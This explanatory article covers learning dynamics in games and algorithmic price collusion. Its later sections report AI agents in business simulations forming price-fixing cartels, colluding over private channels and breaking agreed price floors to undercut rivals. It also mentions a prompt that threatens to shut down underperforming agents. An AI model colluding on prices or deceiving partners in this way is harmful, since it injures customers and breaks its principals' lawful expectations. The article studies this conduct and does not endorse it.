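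The usual test for stability is whether small departures from the equilibrium shrink or grow. Each departure is a combination of a few basic directions, and the part along each direction shrinks or grows at its own rate, which comes from an eigenvalue. The equilibrium is stable if all the rates are negative and unstable if any is positive. An unstable equilibrium that also has a negative rate is called a saddle point.

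An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a small group of deviants cannot invade once almost everyone uses it. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973. Let u(s, t) be the payoff of strategy s against strategy t. Then s is evolutionarily stable if every other strategy t meets one of two conditions:

- u(s, s) > u(t, s), so deviants do worse against the majority, or
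- u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t), so deviants do equally well against the majority, but the majority does better against deviants than they do against one another.

Nash equilibrium only requires u(s, s) ≥ u(t, s), so another strategy t can do equally well against s. Suppose every agent in the stag hunt joins with probability 75%. If a few agents switch to always joining, they still earn 3 against the ordinary agents, the same as ordinary agents earn against each other. But the agents that always join earn 4 against each other, while an ordinary agent earns only 3.75 against one of them, so always joining spreads.

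### Hawk and dove

The standard example is the hawk-dove game. Two agents want a prize worth 2. A hawk fights for it and a dove gives way. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win, and the loser's payoff is −4, so each earns (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. Two doves share the prize.

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Dove** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

In a large population with a share x of hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3x on average and a dove 1 − x. The two are equal when half the population are hawks. The replicator equation becomes

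dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

The share of hawks rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above. A small departure from one half shrinks exponentially at a rate of 0.5. Playing hawk with probability 1/2 is also evolutionarily stable. Every strategy earns 0.5 against this mixed strategy, but the mixed strategy earns (1 − 2q)²/2 more against deviants that play hawk with probability q than those deviants earn against one another.

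Now suppose there are only two agents, which learn separately and play hawk with probabilities x and y. Each gradually raises the probability of whichever action earns more against the other's current mix:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

The half-and-half mix is still an equilibrium, but it has become a saddle point. If both agents are above one half by the same amount, the departure shrinks at a rate of −0.5. If one is above and the other below, it grows at +0.5, because an agent that faces a slightly timid rival gains by fighting more, and the rival then gains by giving way more. Two examples show the difference:

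| Time | Agent that starts at 51% hawk | Its rival, at 49% | Two agents that both start at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| **4** | 57% | 43% | 51.4% |
| **6** | 69% | 31% | 50.5% |
| **8** | 87% | 13% | 50.2% |
| **10** | 97% | 3% | 50.1% |

The identical agents settle on a mix of hawk and dove, while the non-identical agents end up as one hawk and one dove, even though the payoffs and the learning rule are the same in both cases.

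### Copies that cannot drift apart

In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues apply this to AI agents that share the same parameters, the numbers that determine a trained system's behaviour. In games that reward acting differently, identical agents that start alike receive identical updates, so their strategies can never diverge. They converge to the symmetric mix even though it is a saddle point. Karuturi and colleagues call this outcome the "Monoculture Equilibrium".

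The trap requires the copies' updates to stay identical. If each copy learns from its own rounds, chance soon makes the copies differ slightly, and in the table above a slight difference is enough to escape it. The trap is most plausible where one system controls many bodies. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives the example of self-driving cars that run the same decision software, which may force them to play symmetrically.

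At the mix, two hawks meet a quarter of the time, so the pair earns 2 − 4 × 1/4 = 1 in total. A hawk and a dove together earn 2, but the dove earns nothing, less than the 0.5 it earned at the mix. In the two-server game, the gain from switching servers is also 1 − 2y, so learning follows the same equations, but both agents benefit from leaving the mix because each one's payoff rises from 0.5 to 1 once they use different servers.

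Karuturi and colleagues measure the lost welfare with a "Price of Monoculture". The name recalls the older price of anarchy, which is the best possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Dividing the best total by the total at the mix gives 2 in both games.

The loss is not always large. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that the price of anarchy is never more than 2 in a hiring model where employers may all rely on one source of advice. That bound does not hold in hawk-dove. If the damage from a fight falls from 4 to 2.2, agents at the mixed equilibrium play hawk 91% of the time, and the best possible total payoff is 11 times what they earn.

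*The Symmetry Trap* also derives a threshold, δ*, below which differences between the agents' architectures are too small to free them from the mix. The equations above contain no such threshold, since any gap between the agents grows. A threshold requires something that holds the agents back. Limited time can do so to some extent, since agents that start 0.01 points either side of 50% need about nine more units of time to separate than agents that start 1 point either side. Constant random exploration can also pull agents back towards the mix.

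Karuturi and colleagues tested the theory on simple learning agents, on language models in repeated hawk-dove games, and on competing producers. They report sharp changes at the predicted thresholds and significant welfare gaps, with p-values below 10⁻⁸. These p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not measure the size of the gaps.

The saddle-point mechanism does not apply to every game with competing producers. In the game that Yao and colleagues used, if each producer changes its output in proportion to its marginal profit, a departure from equilibrium common to both producers shrinks at a rate of 3, and a difference between them shrinks at a rate of 1. The equilibrium in which both produce 5 is therefore stable, and different agents reach it as reliably as copies do.

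Sharing parameters can also make a bad outcome stable. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation In Shared-policy Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that all used one neural network. The agents settled into low cooperation, even where full cooperation was stable and gave every agent a higher payoff. Random exploration led the shared network to defect in some situations, and this behavior spread to all the agents. The problem disappeared when each agent had its own network.

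### When every improving move raises one number

Some payoff structures guarantee that agents settle. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined potential games, in which a single quantity, the potential, exactly tracks the change in an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. In hawk-dove, the potential is 1 when one agent plays hawk and the other dove, and 0 otherwise. If both play dove, an agent that switches to hawk raises its payoff from 1 to 2. If both play hawk, an agent that switches to dove raises its payoff from −1 to 0. Either switch raises the potential from 0 to 1.

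The potential cannot keep rising when the number of actions is finite, so if agents move one at a time and every move improves the mover's payoff, they must stop at an equilibrium. The agents need not be alike or know each other's payoffs. The potential does not measure welfare, since it is 0 both when two doves share the prize and when two hawks fight over it.

Congestion games, in which the cost of using a road or server depends only on how many agents use it, always have a potential. Because agents minimize costs in these games, a move that benefits the agent making it lowers the potential. The potential is the sum, over all servers, of the cost with one user, the cost with two users, and so on up to the actual number of users. If the cost equals the number of users, two agents on one server give a potential of 1 + 2 = 3, and one agent on each of two servers gives 1 + 1 = 2.

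The guarantee fails when agents move at the same time. Two agents on server A may both see that B is empty and both switch, then both switch back. Each move would have been an improvement if the other agent had stayed.

### Steps that are too large

The same thing can happen to agents that adjust their probabilities instead of switching outright. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) analyses two agents that share two servers, where each server's cost is half its number of users. After every round, each agent multiplies its probability of choosing each server by (1 − ε)^c, where c is the server's expected cost and the step size ε is between 0 and 1, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

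Palaiopanos and colleagues set ε to 1 − e⁻¹⁰, which is very close to 1, and started both agents with the same probability x of using server A. Each round then multiplies the odds x/(1 − x) by e^(5 − 10x). From a start of 60%, the agents go to 36%, 70%, 24% and 81%, and end up alternating between about 14.5% and 85.5%. The paper proves that almost every common starting point other than 50% leads to this cycle. Averaged over time, each server gets half the traffic, as it would at equilibrium, but the agents collide about 75% of the time instead of 50%.

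Smaller steps remove this cycle. Identical agents near 50% return to 50% when the step η = −ln(1 − ε) is below 8, and overshoot it by more each time when η is above 8. In the example, η is 10.

Behaviour can become chaotic when the servers are unequal. Palaiopanos and colleagues made one server 40% more costly per user and increased η to 40. At the equilibrium, both agents use the lower-cost server 75% of the time. Agents that start by using it 40% of the time are at 24% after three rounds, while agents that start at 50% are at 99.7%. There are cycles of every length, and infinitely many starting points from which the agents never settle into any cycle.

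These results assume that both agents start alike. In the example with equal servers, a small difference ends the cycle. If one agent starts by using server A 60% of the time and the other 59%, the gap widens every round, and by the fifth round one uses it 99.6% of the time and the other 0.4%. Differences between agents don't always prevent instability, because many different agents can still overreact to the same news and make demand swing between servers. Competing pricing algorithms can also fail to reach stable prices.

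A small change to the learning rule also works. If agents multiply each probability by 1 − εc instead of (1 − ε)^c, they converge in every congestion game with any number of agents, even if their step sizes differ. The multiplier must stay positive. For the end point to be a Nash equilibrium, agents must also start with some chance of choosing every action, and the resting points must be isolated from one another. In the example with equal servers, this rule takes identical agents from 60% almost exactly to 50% in one round. The two rules are nearly the same when ε is small, so a designer who tested them only with small steps might not notice the difference.

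### Agents that chase each other

Without a potential function, agents can keep changing strategies even if they respond to a long record of past play. In fictitious play, each agent plays a best response to the average of all its opponent's past moves. Shapley showed in 1964 that two such agents can cycle forever in a variant of rock, paper, scissors. Each agent picks A, B or C, and neither earns anything if they match. The first agent earns 2 and the second earns 1 if the first picks A against B, B against C or C against A. These payoffs are reversed for the other mismatches.

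Suppose the first agent starts with A and the second with B. The second would earn 2 instead of 1 by moving to C. The first would then do better with B, the second would do better with A, and so on until they are back where they started. Because each agent responds to an average, it takes longer to change course as the record grows. If agents stay put when two actions look equally good, the first circuit looks like this:

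| First agent picks | Second agent picks | First agent earns | Second agent earns | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A | C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | C | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| B | A | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| C | A | 2 | 1 | 63 |
| C | B | 1 | 2 | 162 |

The averages never settle, because each stay is long compared with everything before it.

Agents can earn more when they fail to converge. In the only equilibrium, both agents choose each action a third of the time, and each earns an average of 1 per round. While they cycle, their actions never match, so each earns 1 or 2 every round, and together they earn 3 instead of 2.

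According to Wikiwand's *Fictitious play*, the method converges in two-player games with finitely many strategies if one player's gain is always the other's loss, if repeated elimination of dominated strategies leaves a single outcome, or if the game has a potential function. It also converges if one player has only two strategies and the payoffs contain no special coincidences. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) gives examples of games that reward matching in which agents that learn this way never coordinate. Agents that eventually forget old rounds and sometimes act at random do coordinate in the long run.

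### Learners that ignore others' payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) showed that the difficulty extends well beyond fictitious play, because no uncoupled learning rule can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. Rival companies' agents will often have to use such rules because they don't know each other's payoffs.

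In one example, three agents are arranged in a ring. Each chooses between two actions and wants to differ from the next agent, so in the only equilibrium all three choose each action half the time. If the third agent's payoff for one kind of mismatch rises by about 4%, the first agent chooses one of its actions 51% of the time in the new equilibrium, while the other two stay at 50%. A rule that always converges must let the first agent stay at 51%.

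But the first agent's own payoffs are the same in both games, and so is the play it sees. It must therefore rest at 51% in the original game too, where it ought to return to 50%. The same argument applies to the other two agents, so none of them corrects its own departures. As a result, the growth rates around the equilibrium add up to zero, and they can't all be negative. (The rates of −0.5 and +0.5 in hawk-dove add up to zero for the same reason: each agent's incentive depends only on the other's mix.)

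The proof assumes that strategies change smoothly and without randomness, that each change depends only on the current strategies, and that small departures shrink at a steady rate. It does not assume that agents are rational or try to improve their payoffs. It also does not show that uncoupled agents fail in any particular game. Hart and Mas-Colell list several families of games in which some uncoupled rules do converge, including two-player potential games and games that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies.

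The producers in Yao and colleagues' experiment guessed a rival's payoffs. A rule based on such a guess is still uncoupled if the guess stays the same when the rival's actual payoffs change, so the result still applies to it.

Hart and Mas-Colell's follow-up paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that uncoupled agents that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium without mixed strategies, where one exists, with probability 1. This has some bearing on language-model agents, which often choose with some randomness and can keep a record of earlier rounds. But the result doesn't limit how long reaching equilibrium may take, and it applies to rules designed for that purpose, not to language models' ordinary behavior.

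### What no smooth learning rule can do

Play can still fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium when players know everyone's payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some games, no continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule, uncoupled or not, has the Nash equilibria as the only places where play can end up or keep returning when tiny errors are allowed along the way.

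In one example, two agents have three strategies each, and the equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all possible strategy pairs has no hole in it, so a rule that brought every starting point to the loop would be like shrinking a solid disc onto its rim without tearing it, which is impossible. Some starting points must therefore lead elsewhere.

A loop of equilibria requires exact coincidences among the payoffs, and almost all games lack them. For games without them, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that works, which is to choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it. They also show that the impossibility extends to approximate equilibria, where agents only have to come within some margin of their best payoff. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, it holds for margins up to about 0.09, and it then also covers a range of games that are similar to the example but lack the exact coincidences.

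In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) narrow the result by pointing out that its proof uses an especially demanding definition of convergence, which treats all the equilibria on the loop alike. Under a weaker definition, moving straight towards a chosen equilibrium works in every game. But the agents must first find that equilibrium, and nobody knows a fast way to do this in general.

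Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that always converges must have steps that are hard to compute, unless there is a fast way to find equilibria. They proved versions of this for particular kinds of rule, but the general conjecture remains open. If it is right, the obstacle for practical agents is computation, which matters more in large games than in small ones like hawk-dove, where people can work out the equilibria by hand.

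### Final play and large populations

Many guarantees for learning algorithms concern the average of play over time, which can look settled while the agents keep cycling, as on the two servers. Researchers have therefore recently studied whether the final play converges. Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic*, prove that it does in symmetric games with two agents and two actions each, including hawk-dove. They apply the result to banks competing for mortgage customers. Exponential weights is the type of rule that produced the cycle on the two servers, so no such guarantee can hold for every step size and starting point.

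Geng, Barfuss and Chen's *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games* studies large populations of Q-learners on a network. Each pair of neighbours plays a game whose payoffs depend on a changing state, such as whether a shared resource is healthy or depleted. The agents' actions affect the state, and the state affects what they learn. With small learning rates, the mix of states settles long before the agents' estimates have changed much, so one can analyse the learning as if that mix were fixed.

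Geng and colleagues derived equations for the whole population on this basis, and their simulations supported the equations. The equations also predicted that cooperation could emerge in some social dilemmas with unfavourable payoffs. The separation between fast states and slow learning depends on small learning steps, so it may not hold for agents that revise their strategies sharply after each round.

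The agents choose an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's estimated payoff and a higher β makes the choice follow the estimates more closely. This rule shows how exploration can keep two different agents on the same strategy in hawk-dove. If an agent's rival plays hawk 40% of the time, hawk is worth 0.2 more than dove. With β at 1, the agent then plays hawk 55% of the time. It is 5 points from a half-and-half mix while its rival is 10 points away, so the departure shrinks and the mix is stable. With β at 4, the agent plays hawk 69% of the time, and slow learners drift apart until one plays hawk about 98% of the time and the other about 2%. The half-and-half mix becomes unstable when β rises above 2. Below 2, even agents that start far apart return to it and fight a quarter of the time.

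## How pricing agents settle above the competitive price

Repeated elimination leads the two sellers to a price of 4, but if they keep competing, the threat of retaliation can hold the price at 6. Whether it does depends on how they retaliate and how much weight they give to later profit.

### Why many prices can last

A price of 6 gives the sellers their highest joint profit, 36 each, but a seller that cuts its price to 4.5 earns 40.5 for one round. Suppose each seller responds to any cut by charging 4 forever, a strategy economists call a grim trigger. A seller that cuts its price then gains 4.5 in profit once but earns 32 instead of 36 in every later round.

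Let δ be the sellers' discount factor, so that the next round's profit has a weight of δ, profit two rounds ahead a weight of δ², and so on. A steady 36 is worth 36/(1 − δ) in total, so keeping the price at 6 is at least as good as cutting it if

36/(1 − δ) ≥ 40.5 + 32δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 36 ≥ 40.5 − 8.5δ. The high price therefore holds if δ is at least 4.5/8.5 = 9/17, or about 0.53. The threat is believable because charging 4 is a best response to a rival that charges 4. The same calculation works for lower prices:

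| Common price | Profit each | Profit from the best cut | Smallest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| **4.5** | 33.75 | 34.03 | 0.14 |
| **5** | 35 | 36.13 | 0.27 |
| **5.5** | 35.75 | 38.28 | 0.40 |
| **6** | 36 | 40.5 | 0.53 |

Sellers with a δ above 0.53 can sustain any common price from 4 to 6, so the payoffs no longer determine the price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that repeated-game theory explains which prices can last but not which ones a given pair of programs will reach.

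The threat also works only if the sellers don't know which round will be the last. If they know, both charge 4 in that round, for the same reason that selfish agents defect at the end of a repeated prisoners' dilemma. They then have nothing to lose by cutting their prices in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### How a Q-learner sets a price

The Q-learners in the fund experiment estimated only what each choice earned at once. The full method also counts what a choice leads to later. A pricing program keeps a table with one row for each state, which here means the pair of prices that the sellers charged in the last round, and one column for each price it could charge now. Each cell holds a number Q(s, a), the program's estimate of all the profit, present and future, that will follow if it charges a in state s. In every round, the program takes four steps:

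1. It finds the row for last round's prices.
2. It charges the price with the highest estimate in that row or, with a probability that shrinks over time, a random price.
3. It observes its profit π and the new state s′.
4. It updates the cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is the highest estimate in the row for the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves.

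Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and both sellers charged 6 last round. Seller A estimates that charging 6 again is worth 720, which is 36 per round forever, and that cutting to 4.5 is worth 724. It cuts and earns 40.5. Its rival tends to charge low prices after a cut, so the best estimate in A's new row is only 690. This round therefore puts the value of cutting at 40.5 + 0.95 × 690 = 696, and A's estimate for cutting falls to 0.85 × 724 + 0.15 × 696 = 719.8. That is below 720, so A will charge 6 again the next time both sellers have charged 6.

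A program can thus learn that price cuts are unprofitable without any prior knowledge of the market or its rival. But learning is slow because the program updates only one cell per round, and the two may never settle because its rival is changing at the same time.

### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran these programs in a simulated market with two sellers. The products differed slightly, each unit cost 1 to make, and customers could also buy nothing. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that maximized joint profit was about 1.92. Each program chose among 15 prices in and around that range and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

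To measure the outcome, they used an index that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the joint-monopoly profit:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the example with prices from 4 to 6, a common price of 5 has an index of (35 − 32)/(36 − 32) = 0.75.

The programs reached an average index between 0.70 and 0.90 for all 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration the researchers tried. In the case they examined most closely, the index was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. It fell below 0.60 when one seller entered and left the market at random.

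Economists call high prices collusion only if the sellers sustain them through rewards and punishments, so Calvano and colleagues tested for these directly. Programs without memory, which cannot punish a price cut, earned little more than the competitive profit. Lowering the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the index to 0.16, and rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price could account for up to 0.12 of that.

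In another test, researchers let two programs settle on their prices and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically responded with a price of about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lowered the total profit of the program that made it.

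After a small forced price cut, both programs charged even less in the next round before prices recovered. Prices would not have fallen further if they had only been drifting back to a resting point. The programs never learned grim triggers, probably because they explored at random, and under a grim trigger one accidental cut would have ended cooperation for a very long time.

Learning took an average of 850,000 rounds with middling settings, which would be several years if a round lasted a few minutes. Firms could train their programs in advance, but when the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

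### Punishment or a failure to learn

Other researchers doubt that high prices among learning programs always depend on punishment. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which Q-learners chose quantities and produced less than at the one-round equilibrium. The learners produced even less when they had no memory and ignored the future, which made punishment impossible. They had apparently failed to find their best responses.

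Too little exploration can keep prices above the competitive level. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, credits this explanation to Abada and Lambin (2023) and to den Boer and colleagues (2022). Suppose seller A tried a price of 4.5 only once, when B was charging 3, and earned 27. A also tried 6 when B was charging 6, and earned 36. If A now stops experimenting, it will keep charging 6 and never discover that a cut to 4.5 would earn 40.5. If B has learned the same way, the price stays at 6 even though neither seller would punish a cut.

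Lee says that Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) trace seemingly collusive prices to the structure of the learning rule. A rule that updates only its estimate for the price just charged can link the two sellers' learning. Suppose the sellers have no memory and can charge only 4 or 6. A seller that charges 4 while its rival charges 6 earns 40, and the rival earns 24. Both start at 4, where each earns 32, and both estimate that 6 is worth slightly less.

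If both happen to try 6 in the same round, each earns 36, so both estimates for 6 rise above 32. Both sellers then charge 6 again, and the estimates keep rising. Each seller now estimates that 6 earns about 36 and 4 earns 32, though either could earn 40 by charging 4 while the other charges 6. With a learning rate of 0.15, trying 4 once would raise its estimate only to 33.2, which is not enough to change the seller's price.

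A program that also calculated what the other price would have earned would find the 40 immediately. Lee reports that Asker and colleagues (2024) found that this feature determines whether prices end up competitive. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to an earlier version of that work, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the programs explore. They maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies, even if they update only their estimate for the price just charged.

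*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that high prices require neither threats nor mistakes. In a simple case, seller A picks one price and keeps it, while seller B always learns the best response to A's price. If A charges p, B settles at 3 + p/4, and A earns p(15 − 1.75p). A's best choice is about 4.29, and B responds with about 4.07. A earns 32.1 and B earns 33.2, so both do better than at the competitive price. The effect is small here, but it involves no threat of retaliation, because A never reacts to what B does.

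The choice of learning method makes a large difference to where prices settle. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard methods with one another and with themselves in a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. After ten million rounds, prices were in the competitive range in 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB and in 5 of the 7 pairings with it. UCB favours prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried. When two copies of it competed, the price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. UCB learned only from its own profits, not from its rival's price, so it could not punish a rival specifically for cutting its price.

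The cause of the high prices matters to anyone considering entering such a market. If the existing sellers have merely failed to learn, a newcomer that undercuts them can keep the extra profit until they improve. Against programs like those of Calvano and colleagues, most price cuts would lose money.

### Language models and the wording of a prompt

Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in the market Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program, and the two could communicate only through prices.

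Both versions of the prompt made long-run profit the top priority. One added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales volume. The researchers ran each version 21 times.

Agents with either prompt charged more than the competitive price. With the prompt that mentioned undercutting, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and the profit index was about 0.55. With the other prompt, prices were higher and profits came close to the monopoly level. The difference was not due to information, since agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more.

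The researchers also told agents with the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, caring less about the future makes collusion harder, but the average price hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that the models ignored the instruction, because it is consistent with any discount factor δ below 1, including values high enough to sustain the monopoly price.

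The agents' notes suggest why they kept prices high. Some contained warnings against starting a price war, and these were more common with the prompt that led to higher prices. To test whether the notes affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose again. This raised its price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes in both cases, but since the effects went in opposite directions, the content of the sentences must have mattered.

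The agents may not have punished price cuts severely enough to deter them. With the prompt that led to higher prices, a 20-cent cut by one agent was followed, on average, by a cut of about 2 cents by the other in the next round, and the response faded after that. If both agents were charging 1.80, one that cut its price to 1.60 for one round would earn about 3.7 more than its usual profit of 32.7, and would lose only about 2.1 later from a response this mild. The agents may have reacted more strongly to large cuts than this average suggests. If they did not, prices stayed high because the agents expected a price war, even though the actual response would have been too weak to make cuts unprofitable.

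In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, and the prompt that had led to higher prices. The average price was 1.79, and average profits corresponded to an index of about 0.43. The newer model still kept prices well above the competitive level, though its profits were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's.

Prompt wording had a similar effect in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. In equilibrium, two bidders who both value an item at v bid v and make no profit. Agents whose prompt mentioned that low bids mean low payments averaged a profit of 0.115v, while those whose prompt mentioned that high bids win more often averaged 0.006v.

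Prices also depend on how a seller connects a model to the market. Bichler and colleagues compared two arrangements in which copies of a model competed for customers who all bought from the cheapest seller. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full list of past prices, including the rival's, could keep prices high. Agents that read only a summary of their own profits and assigned probabilities to a range of prices, updating them every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. When one of these agents raised its price and lost sales, it mostly learned that high prices earn little, so it shifted towards lower ones. A regulator who inspected only the model and the prompt could miss this difference.

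### Agents that can make deals

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game. All had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round three they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

In theory, collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. If all customers buy from the cheapest seller, each of n colluding sellers gets 1/n of the joint profit, while one that undercuts the others slightly takes nearly all of it for one period. If punishment then eliminates all later profits, the high price holds only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Agents that care about long-run profit can meet either condition, but they still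 need a common price, which they can agree on through a private channel or must otherwise find without communicating.

When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but matching alone would not establish it, because sellers of identical goods also charge the same price when they compete fiercely. Knowing whether the price was above the competitive level would settle the question, but Anthropic does not report the price. The matching may also be partly due to the agents being copies of the same model, since copies that see the same listings are likely to choose the same price.

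Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, gives agents more freedom in a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, which includes ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in this version.

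Later models differed in how readily they colluded. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, figures that NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* also reports. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude.

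Opus 4.8 seems to have refrained from raising prices with a competitor because it feared the consequences. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes its reasoning that doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cited ethics instead. The distinction matters for predicting behaviour, because an agent that refrains only for fear of punishment has a reason to collude once it expects none.

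Agents can also break the deals they make. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could email one another under pseudonyms. All bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

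If customers always choose the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal, a one-cent price cut by Sol would nearly triple its profit until the others responded. Agents that agree on a price still have an incentive to undercut it, so they need a way to make undercutting unprofitable.

The agents' instructions may also have encouraged both the deals and the betrayals. *Andon Labs*, an online digest of Anthropic's published safety assessment of its Mythos Preview model, reports that the Arena prompt for that model included a threat to shut down underperforming agents. An agent that wants only to finish ahead gains nothing from a shared high price, since two sellers who charge the same price finish level whether that price is 4 or 6. But if the agent charges 4.5 while its rival charges 6, it earns 40.5 and the rival earns 27. Such an agent has a reason to propose a price floor and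 then break it. If the test with Sol used a similar prompt, Sol's behaviour fits that incentive well.

### Petrol stations with pricing software

The evidence from real markets involves simpler software than these agents. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, including local markets with only two competitors. According to Lee's summary, margins rose after both rivals had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

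The pattern suggests that the increase in margins came from how the two programs interacted. If the software had only helped each station calculate a better price, margins should have risen with the first adoption. The interaction could have involved punishment, linked learning or insufficient exploration, since all three can require two programs. Stations also chose when to adopt the software, so other changes in local markets could account for part of the increase.

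One program alone can raise prices if it reacts faster than its rival. Lee cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. A slower seller gains little by cutting its price if its rival quickly responds to every cut, so it may keep its price high. Seller A is in this position in the example without threats, where it raises its price because it can count on B to follow.

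## What changes when competing sellers run different AI models

In most pricing experiments, every seller runs the same program, but real competitors are more likely to buy their software from different companies. To test whether the payoffs outweigh differences between the models, a researcher can keep the market and instructions fixed and change only which models set the prices.

### Four models in one market

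Lee tested this with four low-cost models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek's Flash. Four sellers competed in an enlarged version of the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised joint profit was 2.05. The same prompt told all the agents to maximise long-run profit. They saw the last 20 rounds of prices along with their own sales and profits, but could not communicate and did not know the demand formula.

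Sellers in this market have a strong incentive to undercut each other. If all four charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. If one cuts its price to 1.50 and the others keep theirs at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and each of the others earns 0.08, about what they would earn under full competition.

Lee tested 11 line-ups: each model alone, every pair of models with two sellers each, and all four models together. Each line-up played 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the results are averages over the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if at most five of those rounds had a price change of more than half a cent. The single-model markets came out as follows:

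| Model | Opening price | Final price | Collusion index | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| **Gemini** | 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
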